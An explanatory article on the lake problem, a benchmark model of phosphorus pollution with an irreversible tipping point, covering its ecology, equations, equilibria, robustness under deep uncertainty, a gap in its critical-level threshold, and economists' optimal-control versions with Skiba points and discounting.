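# The lake problem: a benchmark for choosing pollution policies that hold up under uncertainty

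## What the lake problem is and the ideas it needs

The lake problem is a small simulation model of a town that pollutes the lake beside it. Every year the town decides how much phosphorus to release. Releasing it benefits the town economically, because farming, industry and building produce phosphorus and holding it back costs money. Too much phosphorus turns the lake green with algae, and past a certain level the lake stays green even if the town stops polluting. The town has to choose a policy for many years ahead, commonly a hundred, while rain and streams wash in a varying amount of phosphorus that it can't control.

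The town and lake are imaginary. Ecologists and economists devised the model in the late 1990s to study lake management. Researchers in decision analysis later adopted it as a shared test case for methods that search for policies and then check how well those policies hold up when their assumptions are wrong.

### Eutrophication and the two states of the lake

Eutrophication is the over-enrichment of water with nutrients. Carpenter, Brock and Hanson (1999), in *Ecological and Social Dynamics in Simple Models of Ecosystem Management*, called it the most widespread water quality problem in the United States. The nutrients make algae grow rapidly, and some of these algae are toxic. When the algae die, bacteria break them down and use up the oxygen in the water, which suffocates fish. People can no longer use the water for drinking, irrigation or swimming.

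A clear lake with few nutrients is oligotrophic, a nutrient-rich lake thick with algae is eutrophic, and a lake in between is mesotrophic. Scientists sort lakes into these classes mainly by the concentration of phosphorus in the water, according to *Seasonal characteristics of phosphorus sorption by sediments from plain lakes* (2018). In the lake problem, the phosphorus level is the only measure of the lake's condition.

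Algae also need carbon and nitrogen, but there is evidence for focusing on phosphorus, much of it from experiments on whole lakes in the Experimental Lakes Area in Ontario, Canada. In 1973 researchers there divided Lake 226 with a plastic curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. The large algal bloom appeared in the half with phosphorus. By the time of Schindler's 2012 review, *The dilemma of controlling cultural eutrophication of lakes*, neighbouring Lake 227 had received phosphorus and no other added nutrient for 22 years. It did not run short of nitrogen in the long run, because some cyanobacteria take nitrogen from the air and the lake recycled it. Schindler concluded that cutting phosphorus is the only method with a record of success, but other scientists want controls on nitrogen as well. The lake problem leaves out nitrogen, in line with Schindler's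 view.

Phosphorus reaches lakes in sewage and in rain that runs off fertilised fields, streets and construction sites. Carpenter and colleagues pointed out that reducing this runoff can be expensive, and that it requires either farmers to change their behaviour or the government to intervene on private land. The model therefore gives emissions a benefit, which represents the profits from farming and development that a stricter policy would reduce.

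Many lakes recover once less phosphorus flows in. Schindler lists Lake Washington, Lake Geneva and Lake Constance among them. Recovery can be slow, however, because sediments release phosphorus they have taken up over decades. In some shallow eutrophic lakes, sediments supply 90 per cent of the phosphorus that enters the water in summer. According to Schindler, this release can delay full recovery by 10 to 40 years.

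Other lakes show hysteresis, which means that they recover at a lower nutrient load than the one at which they deteriorated. In PCLake, the lake simulator used in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* (2017), clear water turns turbid at a much higher load than the one at which turbid water clears. Between the two loads, a lake can be in either state, depending on its history. A manager who wants to restore clear water must therefore cut inputs far below the load at which the lake turned turbid, and keep them there. In the worst case, no cut is deep enough and the lake needs some other intervention.

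The benchmark usually models this worst case. Its lake has a critical level of phosphorus. Below that level, the lake would clean itself if all inflow stopped. Above it, the sediments return phosphorus faster than the lake loses it, so phosphorus keeps rising even with no inflow. "Irreversible" here means only that the town cannot undo the damage by changing its emissions, which are all it controls in the model.

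### Chance variation and deep uncertainty

Suppose the town knows from long records that natural inflow, the phosphorus that reaches the lake from sources outside the town's control, averages 0.02 a year (in the model's dimensionless units) with a known spread. The town cannot predict next year's inflow, but it can work out how often high-inflow years will occur and plan for those odds. This is chance variation, also called well-characterised uncertainty. In the model, natural inflow follows a lognormal distribution, which has no values below zero and a longer tail on the high side.

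Now suppose the records cover only a few years. One hydrologist estimates from them an average of 0.01, another estimates 0.03, and neither can persuade the other. The town no longer has a single set of odds to plan for. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) called this deep uncertainty and gave the usual definition in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND Corporation study of long-term policy. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, what probabilities to attach to its uncertain quantities, or how to value the outcomes.

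Singh, Reed and Keller (2015), in *Many-objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem*, added a disagreement much like the hydrologists' to the lake problem. They used nine candidate distributions of natural inflow, with averages from 0.01 to 0.03, and did not say which was most likely. Other versions of the problem also include uncertainty about how the lake itself behaves and how much weight future years deserve.

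If we give the two hydrologists even odds and blend their distributions into one, the resulting policy depends on odds for which nobody has evidence. A party that rejects the odds has little reason to accept the policy. Singh and colleagues add that people tend to prefer a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961, and that a blended distribution hides this difference from them.

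### Scenarios and realizations

A simulation has to keep deep uncertainty separate from chance variation. In *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020) use "scenario" for one setting of the deeply uncertain quantities and "realization" for one random draw of the chance variation within that setting.

An invented example shows how scenarios, realizations and reliability fit together. In one scenario, the removal rate (the share of its phosphorus that the lake loses each year) is 0.42 and the average natural inflow is 0.02. A computer draws 100 random series of natural inflow, each a hundred years long, and runs the town's policy against each one, producing 100 realizations. If the lake stays below the critical level throughout 93 of them and crosses it for good halfway through the other seven, it is below that level 96.5 per cent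 of the time across all years and realizations. That percentage is the policy's reliability in that scenario. Lowering the removal rate to 0.30 creates a new scenario, with its own 100 realizations and probably lower reliability.

Authors define "scenario" and "state of the world" differently. For Lempert and colleagues, a scenario combines a guess about how the world works with a choice of strategy. Singh and colleagues count every random series as a separate "state of the world", with 10,000 for each of their nine distributions. The definition affects what a percentage means. If each series counts as a state of the world, a policy that fails in one series out of nine whichever distribution is right has the same success rate as a policy that never fails under eight of the distributions and always fails under the ninth. A town might well feel differently about the two, since the first carries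 a steady, moderate risk and the second is a bet that one of the experts is wrong.

### Trade-offs and robustness

The town's farmers and factory owners want to emit more, its anglers and regulators want clean water, and nobody likes a policy that changes sharply from one year to the next. The table gives four invented policies, each a list of yearly emissions set in advance. The discounted benefit is the sum of yearly gains, with later years counting for less. The two middle columns give results in a single scenario, and the last two show how often each policy meets certain minimum standards in ten scenarios.

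| Policy | Discounted benefit | Reliability | Scenarios with benefit of at least 0.25 and reliability of at least 80% | Scenarios with benefit of at least 0.5 and reliability of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, heavy emissions | 1.2 | 55% | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B, moderate emissions | 0.8 | 90% | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| C, light emissions | 0.3 | 99% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| D, uneven emissions | 0.6 | 85% | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

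In the single scenario, policy D does worse than B on both benefit and reliability, so nobody who cares only about those two objectives would pick it. Among A, B and C, any gain in benefit reduces reliability, so the choice depends on which matters more. Economists call policies like A, B and C Pareto-optimal, after Vilfredo Pareto. A computer search of a hard problem usually cannot prove that nothing better exists, so the lake literature uses the term "Pareto-approximate set" for the policies the search found that no other found policy beats on every objective.

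The older practice is to assign clean water a monetary value in advance, combine everything into one measure of welfare, and compute the single best policy. Singh and colleagues object that a formula chosen in advance often fails to capture what a varied group of people wants, and that it keeps them from seeing the alternatives. A Pareto-approximate set lets the parties see what they would give up under each compromise before they choose one, but it doesn't provide a rule for choosing.

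A policy may also look good only because the search used a scenario that suited it. Lempert and colleagues therefore recommended looking for robust strategies, which perform tolerably well compared with the alternatives in many plausible futures, rather than the best strategy for one forecast. Studies of the lake often measure robustness as the share of scenarios in which a policy meets all of a set of minimum standards, although there are several other measures.

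The last two columns of the table are counts of this sort. They rest on the assumption that discounting is the same in all ten scenarios, so each list of emissions earns the same benefit in every scenario and only the lake's response differs. With a modest standard for benefit, the light policy C is the most robust. If the standard is raised to 0.5, C fails in every scenario because it never earns more than 0.3, and B becomes the most robust. A robustness score always depends on what the parties have agreed to call acceptable and on the range of scenarios they chose to test.

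Bartholomew and Kwakkel note that robust policies are seldom the best ones in any individual state of the world. They call this loss by its established name, the price of robustness. Policy C provides only a quarter of the benefit of policy A, but the lake rarely tips under it.

### What makes the lake a useful benchmark

*Improving Multi-Objective Management of Water Quality Tipping Points* (Quinn and Reed, 2015) says that the lake problem has rich dynamics, takes little computing and is mathematically difficult. The combination matters because many problems are either easy and quick to run or hard and very slow.

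A single run updates one number a hundred times, which takes a fraction of a second. This speed makes large searches practical. For one of their methods, Bartholomew and Kwakkel allowed 500,000 trials of candidate policies per search and repeated the search from 50 different random starts, for a total of 25 million trials. If each trial took a minute, as it might with a detailed model of a real river basin, a single processor would need almost 48 years. Each trial on the lake also involves many realizations, so the lake model saves even more time than this comparison shows.

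The difficulty comes mostly from the threshold. A slight increase in emissions brings slightly more benefit and does little harm when the lake is far below the threshold, but can push the lake past it when the lake is close. Some of the most profitable policies are therefore very similar to disastrous ones. Randomness makes the search harder, because a policy's score depends on which inflows the computer draws, and a poor policy can score well by luck unless the search averages over enough draws. The objectives also conflict, so the search must find a range of good compromises rather than a single answer.

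The lake problem can stand in for other problems with the same features, such as the collapse of fisheries and abrupt climate change, which Singh and colleagues mention. It represents them only in outline. Carpenter and colleagues described their own lake simulations as metaphors that illustrate general patterns of behaviour and are unsuited to specific predictions, and this is also true of the lake problem.

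### Where the problem came from

The model goes back to *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change* (Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock, 1999), which gave an equation for the lake's phosphorus and studied how much pollution a manager should allow. From 2003, economists produced their own versions, including one by Mäler and colleagues and one by Dechert and Brock in a working paper called *The lake game*. *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses* (Lempert and Collins, 2007) then used a simple simulation to compare three approaches to a threshold whose location is unknown: maximising expected utility (choosing the policy with the best average welfare), taking precautions, and seeking robustness. The versions with several objectives date from 2015. Singh and colleagues gave the town five objectives, and *Confronting tipping points* (Ward, Singh and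 colleagues, 2015) offered the lake as a benchmark for evolutionary algorithms, which search by recombining and altering the better solutions in a population of candidates. In both, the town commits at the outset to a fixed schedule of emissions. *Direct policy search for robust multi-objective management* (Quinn, Reed and Keller, 2017) replaced the schedule with a feedback rule, which sets each year's emission from the observed phosphorus level. The lake has also become a stock example for software and teaching. The online summary *The Lake Problem* lists demonstrations of two analysis packages, the EMA Workbench and OpenMORDM, and Reed's research group publishes a training course, *The Shallow Lake Problem*, in which students program the lake in Python and look for its tipping points.

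## The lake equation and its point of no return

The model tracks one number, the lake phosphorus level, and updates it once a year:

X(t+1) = X(t) − b·X(t) + R(t) + a(t) + Y(t)

Here X(t) is the phosphorus level in year t, a(t) is the town's emission and Y(t) is the natural inflow. R(t) is recycling, the phosphorus that returns to the water from the lake bed, and it equals the fraction X(t)^q / (1 + X(t)^q). The term b·X(t) is removal, the phosphorus that leaves the water during the year, and b is the removal rate. According to Singh and colleagues, phosphorus leaves the water by settling to the bottom, flowing out of the lake, or being taken up by animals and bottom-dwelling plants.

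Suppose that b is 0.42, q is 2 and the lake starts the year at 0.30. The town emits 0.02 and natural inflow adds another 0.02. The lake loses 0.126 through removal and gets back 0.083 through recycling, so it ends the year at 0.297. (Figures in this section without a named source are the author's own calculations from the equation, rounded.)

The equation has no physical units. *The Economics of Shallow Lakes* (Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw, 2000) starts from a version with units, in which r is the maximum rate at which phosphorus can be recycled back into the water and m is the phosphorus level at which recycling reaches half that rate. The paper then measures phosphorus in multiples of m, so recycling runs at half its maximum when X = 1. In the yearly equation, recycling can never exceed 1 unit a year, so an emission of 0.1 is a tenth of that maximum.

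Mäler and colleagues model the lake in continuous time, whereas the benchmark uses yearly steps. The survey *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* (2021) notes that parameter values generally differ between the two forms, much as a continuously compounded interest rate differs from an annual one. With the same values of b and q, however, both forms have the same resting levels.

### Why recycling follows an S-shaped curve

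Removal is proportional: twice the phosphorus means twice the removal. Recycling isn't, and this is where the tipping point comes from.

In a deep lake, phosphorus recycling is low at first because iron in the mud binds phosphorus as long as the water above it contains oxygen. Recycling climbs steeply once rotting algae have used up the oxygen in the deep water, because the iron then dissolves and releases the phosphorus, which feeds more algae. It levels off once the deep water has no oxygen for the whole summer, because extra algae then make little further difference.

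Shallow lakes mix to the bottom, so their deep water doesn't get cut off from the air in this way, yet economists usually call this equation the shallow lake model. Wagener (2013), in *Shallow lake economics run deep*, explains the curve for shallow lakes through their plants. Algae cloud the water and shade out the large water plants. Tiny animals that eat algae hide among these plants by day, so when the plants are gone, fish catch more of the animals. The mud also stirs up more easily without roots to hold it. Wagener uses the fraction in the equation to represent all of these feedbacks together. The calculations are the same under either explanation.

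The recycling exponent q sets how abruptly recycling climbs. For every q, the curve passes through 0.5 at X = 1, with slope q/4. A higher q means less recycling below X = 1 and more above it, so the curve is closer to a step. The table shows the effect at b = 0.42. Its last two columns give the critical level and the largest constant inflow, from the town and nature combined, that a clean lake can take indefinitely.

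| q | Recycling at X = 0.3 | Recycling at X = 1.5 | Critical level | Largest constant inflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.692 | 0.545 | 0.046 |
| 3 | 0.026 | 0.771 | 0.794 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.151 |

*Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes* notes that authors usually set q to 2 because it makes the algebra easier, and that a higher value would not change the lake's general behaviour much. That is true, but the value of q matters a great deal to a town choosing a policy, because the lake with q = 4 can take more than three times as much phosphorus every year as the lake with q = 2.

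### Where the lake comes to rest

Net removal is the amount of phosphorus the lake clears in a year, which is removal minus recycling. The phosphorus level falls when net removal is greater than the inflow and rises when it is smaller. When the two are equal, the lake is at an equilibrium.

These are the values for b = 0.42 and q = 2:

| Phosphorus level | Removal | Recycling | Net removal |
|---|---|---|---|
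| 0.1 | 0.042 | 0.010 | 0.032 |
| 0.2 | 0.084 | 0.038 | 0.046 |
| 0.3 | 0.126 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 0.4 | 0.168 | 0.138 | 0.030 |
| 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| 0.6 | 0.252 | 0.265 | −0.013 |
| 1.0 | 0.420 | 0.500 | −0.080 |
| 1.5 | 0.630 | 0.692 | −0.062 |
| 2.0 | 0.840 | 0.800 | 0.040 |

Net removal rises at first, peaks a little above X = 0.2 and then shrinks as recycling grows faster than removal. It turns negative at a point between X = 0.5 and X = 0.6, beyond which the lake gains phosphorus even if none flows in. It becomes positive again at high phosphorus levels, where recycling has levelled off and removal keeps growing.

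To find the equilibria with no inflow, set recycling equal to removal:

X^q / (1 + X^q) = bX

One solution is X = 0, a lake with no phosphorus. For the others, divide both sides by X:

X^(q−1) / (1 + X^q) = b

For q above 1, the left side starts at zero, rises to a single peak and falls back towards zero. Its derivative is zero at the peak, where X^q = q − 1, and the peak's height is (q−1)^((q−1)/q) / q. If b is below that height, the equation has two solutions. The lower one is the critical level and the upper one is the polluted equilibrium. If b is above that height, the only solution is X = 0, and the lake always cleans itself once inflow stops.

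With q = 2 the peak height is 0.5 and the equation becomes bX² − X + b = 0. Its solutions are

X = (1 ± √(1 − 4b²)) / (2b)

The lecture slides *System Dynamics* (2024) work through a different lake, with q = 2.5 and b = 0.4, and find equilibria at 0, 0.67 and 2.2.

The critical level is an unstable equilibrium. A lake exactly at that level would stay there, but the slightest change would send it down toward zero or up toward the polluted equilibrium. Those two equilibria are stable, because the lake returns to them after a small disturbance.

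As long as b is less than 1, if two otherwise identical lakes receive the same inflow, the one with the higher level this year will also have the higher level next year. A lake that starts below an unstable equilibrium therefore can't jump over it in a yearly step unless the inflow changes.

### Reversible, hysteretic and irreversible lakes

Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999) sorted polluted lakes by how they respond when people reduce the phosphorus flowing in and do nothing else. A reversible lake recovers at once and in proportion to the cut. A hysteretic lake recovers only after an extreme cut that lasts for some time. An irreversible lake does not recover, no matter how large the cut is.

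A lake's class depends on how net removal changes as phosphorus increases. In a reversible lake, net removal always rises, so each inflow has exactly one equilibrium. In a hysteretic lake, it rises, dips and rises again, but stays above zero, so the lake clears if the town reduces inflow below the bottom of the dip. In an irreversible lake, the dip goes below zero. Inflow can't be negative, so the town can't reduce it enough to clear the lake.

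The dip goes below zero when b is less than the peak height derived above, which is 0.5 for q = 2. The dip disappears altogether when b exceeds the steepest slope of the recycling curve. For q = 2 that slope is 3√3/8, or about 0.65, and it occurs at X = 1/√3. Mäler and colleagues give the same two boundaries, so with q = 2:

- a lake with b below 0.5 is irreversible
- a lake with b between 0.5 and about 0.65 is hysteretic
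- a lake with b above about 0.65 is reversible.

Mäler and colleagues classify a lake at the lower boundary, b = 0.5, as irreversible, and one at the upper boundary, b = 3√3/8, as having a single equilibrium for every inflow.

Both boundaries rise with q. At q = 4, a lake is irreversible if b is below 0.57, and no removal rate under 1 makes it reversible.

Mäler and colleagues used b = 0.6 for most of their analysis, which gives a hysteretic lake. The lake turns green when the constant inflow passes 0.102, and to clear it, the surrounding communities must cut inflow to about 0.09. They can then let inflow rise a little. At b = 0.52 the gap between the two thresholds is much wider. The lake turns green at an inflow of about 0.074 and clears only below 0.020.

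The mathematical test for a reversible lake is looser than the description by Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock. Wagener uses b = 0.68 to illustrate a lake without a tipping point, but the response at that value is far from proportional. Raising a constant inflow by 7 per cent, from 0.138 to 0.147, moves the equilibrium from 0.45 to 0.70. The town can undo this by reducing inflow again.

Natural inflow also raises the removal rate that separates hysteretic from irreversible lakes. The boundary of 0.5 assumes that inflow can fall to zero, but the town controls only its own emissions. If natural inflow is a steady 0.02 a year, a polluted lake with q = 2 needs a removal rate above about 0.52 to clear, even if the town emits nothing. A lake with b = 0.51 is therefore irreversible for this town, although the usual definition classes it as hysteretic.

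When cutting pollution can't restore a lake, Mäler and colleagues suggest changing b, for example by releasing a certain type of fish to alter the lake's animal life. The benchmark doesn't give the town this option. It also leaves out hysteretic and reversible lakes, since its usual range for b stops at 0.45.

### The standard lake

Most versions of the benchmark start from b = 0.42 and q = 2. Kwakkel's (2017) example code for reproducing the study by Quinn and colleagues, *optimization_lake_model_dps.py*, uses these values as defaults and labels 0.42 "irreversible" in a comment. With these values, the formula for q = 2 gives a critical level of 0.545 and a polluted equilibrium of 1.84. The two always multiply to 1 when q = 2, so a lake with a lower critical level has a higher polluted equilibrium.

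Net removal peaks at 0.0464, when the phosphorus level is about 0.23, so 0.0464 is the largest constant inflow that the lake can take. With natural inflow at 0.02, the town can emit about 0.026 every year. The benchmark usually lets the town emit up to 0.1, nearly four times as much.

The next table shows how a constant inflow changes the equilibria of the standard lake.

| Total inflow each year | Clean equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Polluted equilibrium |
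|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.545 | 1.84 |
| 0.02 | 0.055 | 0.453 | 1.92 |
| 0.04 | 0.143 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| 0.046 | 0.211 | 0.256 | 2.02 |
| 0.12 | none | none | 2.28 |

As inflow grows, the clean equilibrium rises and the unstable one falls, until they meet and vanish. Wagener describes the distance between them as the lake's resilience, because when it is small, a small disturbance can push the lake into the polluted state. With natural inflow alone, the distance is about 0.40. At a total inflow of 0.046, it is only 0.045, so one wet year that washed in an extra 0.05 could push a lake at its clean equilibrium past the unstable equilibrium. A town that emits 0.026 a year is therefore safe only if natural inflow hardly varies.

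A lower removal rate sharply reduces the town's allowance. At b = 0.30, the largest allowable constant inflow is 0.023, which leaves the town 0.003 a year after subtracting natural inflow. In the slides *Eutrophication Modeling Example* (2023), which use q = 2.5 and b = 0.2, a constant inflow of 0.05 leaves no clean equilibrium, so the lake is bound to turn green.

### Seven years of heavy emissions

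Suppose the town starts with a perfectly clean standard lake and emits 0.1 every year, with natural inflow fixed at 0.02. The total of 0.12 is well above the 0.046 that the lake can take, so we already know how this ends. The phosphorus level in the first seven years is

0.12, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.44, 0.53, 0.65

The lake passes the critical level of 0.545 in year 7. The level rises by 0.12 in the first year, by 0.08 in each of the next two and by 0.07 in the fourth, so the lake could appear to be stabilizing. Growth then speeds up as recycling adds more each year. Recycling adds 0.01 between years 1 and 2, and 0.22 between years 6 and 7, which is more than the town and nature supply together. If the town keeps polluting, the lake reaches 1.16 by year 10 and eventually settles at 2.28.

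Smaller excesses take much longer to show. If the town emits 0.03 a year instead of 0.1, it exceeds the sustainable amount by less than 0.004. The phosphorus level reaches 0.22 after 20 years and 0.26 after 30, then rises faster and crosses the critical level in year 53. Emitting 0.026 a year would keep the level at or below 0.21 permanently. A manager who looked only at the phosphorus readings would struggle to tell these two policies apart for the first two decades.

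### When a lake that counts as safe is already lost

The benchmark counts a year as safe if the phosphorus level is below the critical level. Kwakkel's code calculates that critical level by setting recycling equal to removal, ignoring inflow. But in the model, natural inflow continues even if the town cuts its own emissions to zero, so the lake will then recover only if removal exceeds recycling plus natural inflow.

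With natural inflow steady at 0.02, the town's true point of no return is 0.453, the unstable equilibrium in the second row of the table above. If the lake's phosphorus is between 0.453 and the official critical level of 0.545, it will keep rising whatever the town does.

The lake in the seven-year example passes through this gap. In year 5 the level is 0.436. If the town stops emitting then, the lake recovers slowly, and the level falls below 0.1 in year 27. In year 6 the level is 0.532, which still counts as safe under the benchmark. But if the town stops in year 6, the level still rises to 0.549 the following year and continues to the polluted equilibrium at 1.92. The benchmark first records a failure in year 7, two years after the last chance to save the lake.

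The delay can be much longer. A lake with a phosphorus level of 0.46, no emissions from the town and a natural inflow of 0.02 gains less than 0.002 in the first year. It crosses the critical level 14 years later, and until then every year counts as safe.

With natural inflow, the lake recovers once releases stop only if pollution is below the lower line. Descriptions of the benchmark can obscure this. *Investigating Composite Modeling in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Scientific Design* (2026), which uses the lake as a test problem, correctly explains that above the critical level pollution keeps rising even if releases stop, but a reader could easily conclude that the lake recovers from any level below that.

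The point of no return depends on the natural inflow. In the standard lake, it is 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40 for steady inflows of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 respectively, the averages that Singh and colleagues considered. Their critical level, which they set at 0.5 rather than 0.545, is exactly right for an inflow of 0.01 but too high for the other two. Because real inflow varies from year to year, even the correct threshold is only approximate. A run of wet years can push a lake that is slightly below it past the point of no return, and a run of dry years can bring back a lake that is slightly above it.

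In Kwakkel's code, the town always emits at least 0.01 a year. Together with a natural inflow of 0.02, that keeps the total inflow at 0.03 or more, which lowers the point of no return further, to 0.40.

The error is small for a policy that tips the lake early in a hundred-year simulation, because the lake soon crosses the critical level and the remaining years count as failures. The error matters more when the lake tips near the end. A policy that brings the lake to 0.50 in the final year gets a perfect reliability score, even though the town can no longer save the lake.

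## The economist's lake: one measure of welfare and its optimum

Economists first combined the gain from emitting and the harm from dirty water in one number, and looked for the emissions that make it as large as possible. In the simplest version, the town maximises

Σ δ^t · [α·a(t) − β·X(t)²]

Here α is the gain from one unit of emission and β sets the damage from a polluted lake. The damage grows with the square of the phosphorus level, so a lake at 0.4 does four times as much harm as a lake at 0.2. The discount factor δ is slightly below 1 and gives later years less weight. It equals 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the yearly discount rate. (As before, figures without a named source are the author's own calculations.)

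### A target level that can jump

This sum is easier to maximise than it looks. The year's emission is the difference between next year's phosphorus level and the level the lake would reach without the town. If we substitute that difference for a(t) and collect the terms that belong to the same year, then with q = 2 every year after the first contributes

α·[(ρ + b)·X − X²/(1 + X²) − Y] − β·X²

This expression depends only on that year's phosphorus level. If natural inflow is steady and nothing caps emissions, the best policy is to bring the lake immediately to the level that maximises the expression and keep it there.

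The standard lake has b = 0.42 and a natural inflow of 0.02, and β is set here to a twentieth of α. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the best phosphorus level is 0.23, almost exactly the level at which the lake can take the largest constant inflow. The town releases 0.21 into a clean lake in the first year and about 0.026 a year after that. The expression has a second, lower peak at a phosphorus level of 4.15, far into the polluted state. Raising the discount rate alone past about 2.7 per cent makes the second peak the higher one, and the target jumps from 0.23 to about 4.2.

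These targets assume that the town knows the lake exactly and can adjust at once. Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock calculated the phosphorus inputs that maximise discounted net benefits, and found that the best input is usually lower if the weather makes inflows vary, if the policy takes effect late, or if the lake's parameters are uncertain. The three researchers advised managers to set targets below the optimum of a model that ignores these complications, because real lakes have all of them. They thought the same might apply to greenhouse gases and acid deposition.

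The main reason is that overestimating b does much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose the town emits 0.026 a year because it believes b is 0.42. If b is really 0.44, the lake could have taken another 0.005 a year, and the town has lost a little income. If b is really 0.40, the lake can take only 0.022 a year from the town, so it eventually tips. Delay is dangerous for a similar reason. In the earlier example of heavy emissions, stopping in year 5 saved the lake, but stopping in year 6 did not.

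*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) combines random shocks with an unknown threshold in a model of a reserve that a decision maker gradually uses up. Earlier models of this kind left out shocks unrelated to the threshold. In the new model, there is no immediate risk of tipping while the reserve is above its lowest past level, which it has already survived. The equivalent for a lake would be the highest phosphorus level it has survived so far.

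### The conditions for an optimum

Mäler and colleagues , working in continuous time, replaced the straight-line benefit with a logarithm. Their planner maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) · [ln a(t) − c·X(t)²] dt

The damage weight c measures how much the community cares about clean water relative to emissions. The benefit from emissions is logarithmic, so doubling them always adds the same amount of welfare, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The planner therefore spreads emissions over time rather than releasing them in one burst. This version of the model has no natural inflow.

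Finding the best path starts with assigning each unit of phosphorus in the lake a cost, μ, equal to the future welfare it destroys. Economists call μ a shadow cost because nobody pays it. The derivation then takes four steps.

1. Another unit of emission raises ln a by 1/a and puts one more unit of phosphorus in the lake. At the optimum the gain equals the cost, so 1/a = μ.

2. An extra unit of phosphorus does damage at the rate 2cX. Removal takes it away at the rate b, but it also sets off more recycling, at a rate equal to the slope of the recycling curve, r′(X) = 2X/(1 + X²)². Taking discounting into account, the shadow cost changes at the rate (ρ + b − r′(X))·μ − 2cX.

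3. At a steady state the shadow cost is constant, which gives μ = 2cX / (ρ + b − r′(X)).

4. The phosphorus level is also constant, so emissions equal net removal, a = bX − X²/(1 + X²). Putting this together with steps 1 and 3 gives

ρ + b − r′(X) = 2cX · [bX − X²/(1 + X²)]

For b = 0.6, c = 1 and a discount rate of 3 per cent, Mäler and colleagues found a single solution, with a phosphorus level of 0.353 and emissions of 0.101. This lake turns green at a constant inflow of 0.102, so the optimum leaves a margin of about 1 per cent. Wagener considers such a small margin fairly typical of maximising behaviour, and warns that a small error in the model or a random shock could turn the real lake green.

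The best path satisfies these conditions, but some inferior paths may too. The planner therefore has to find every steady state, trace the paths that lead to each one and compare their total welfare.

### When the starting level decides the future

The steady-state condition can have three solutions because the recycling curve steepens and then flattens. The curve is steepest near X = 0.58, where an extra unit of phosphorus causes so much recycling that the unit's shadow cost is very high. A planner avoids phosphorus levels near this point but may settle below or above them.

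Wagener analyses a lake with b = 0.55, c = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3 per cent. The lake has a clean steady state at 0.35, with emissions of 0.08, and a polluted one at 1.76, with emissions of 0.21. The planner would not keep the lake at the third solution, 0.93. From a starting level of about 0.85, two plans produce the same welfare. One begins with very low emissions, raises them gradually and ends in the clean state. The other keeps emissions high throughout and ends in the polluted state. The first plan is better from lower starting levels and the second from higher ones.

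Economists call such a starting level a Skiba point, after A. K. Skiba, who described one in a model of economic growth in 1978. Unlike the critical level, it depends on the planner's preferences as well as on the lake. In Wagener's example, a lake at 1.0 could still recover if emissions stayed low for long enough, because b is above 0.5 and there is no natural inflow. The planner leaves it polluted because, at the chosen damage weight and discount rate, clean water is not worth the emissions the town would have to give up.

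Mäler and colleagues use the shadow cost to prove that there is only one such point. Over a range of starting levels, the planner can choose between a plan that leads to the clean state and one that leads to the polluted state. The clean plan is better at the lower end of the range, and the polluted plan is better at the upper end. As the starting level rises, each plan's welfare falls at a rate equal to its shadow cost, 1/a. The polluted plan has higher emissions, so its welfare falls more slowly. The clean plan's welfare minus the polluted plan's therefore decreases across the whole range and equals zero only once.

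Skiba points also arise with other welfare functions and in systems other than lakes. In 2023, Bayón, Fortuny Ayuso and colleagues replaced the usual welfare function with one they considered more realistic and still found Skiba points for some parameter values. *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025) describes a harvested stock that breeds slowly when it is small. If the stock starts above a certain level, the planner cuts harvests until the stock grows back into the fast-breeding state. If it starts below that level, recovery would take too much sacrifice, so the planner leaves it depleted.

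### The damage weight and the discount rate

Frank Ramsey argued in 1928 that giving future welfare less weight is "ethically indefensible". Wagener shows that a planner who follows Ramsey and maximises average welfare over unlimited time chooses among the same steady states as a planner who must fix one emission level for ever. This makes the undiscounted case easy to calculate. The table shows the candidate steady states for b = 0.6 when welfare is ln a − cX².

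| Damage weight c | Clean candidate: level, emission, welfare | Polluted candidate: level, emission, welfare | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.100, −2.41 | none | clean |
| 0.5 | 0.36, 0.101, −2.35 | 1.51, 0.212, −2.70 | clean |
| 0.35 | 0.37, 0.102, −2.33 | 1.80, 0.317, −2.29 | polluted |

As c falls, the clean candidate hardly moves, because it is already close to the tipping point. The polluted candidate appears and improves until it gives higher welfare than the clean one. This switch comes between c = 0.37 and c = 0.36, in agreement with Mäler and colleagues. A difference of 0.01 in how people value clean water can therefore change the recommended phosphorus level almost fivefold.

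If b is below 0.5, tipping is irreversible, and Wagener finds a range of damage weights for which a period of inattention makes the community lose welfare that no later policy can recover.

Discounting favours pollution because the gain from emitting comes immediately and much of the damage comes later. The effect is strongest near the tipping point, as the formula for the shadow cost shows. At the optimum that Mäler and colleagues calculated, recycling offsets most of the removal, so the denominator without discounting, b − r′(X), is only 0.041. A discount rate of 0.03 raises it to 0.071 and cuts the shadow cost at that phosphorus level by 42 per cent. The same rate would have little effect in a lake with weak recycling.

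With b = 0.6 and c = 1, there is only one steady state when the discount rate is below about 10 per cent. At a rate of 15 per cent there are three, at 0.53, 0.75 and 1.29. Rates this high are unusual in public policy, but Wagener notes that the Dutch government used a standard rate of 7 per cent before replacing it with 2.5 per cent plus a project-specific supplement. Damage 50 years away has about 3 per cent of the weight of damage today at a rate of 7 per cent, and 29 per cent at a rate of 2.5 per cent.

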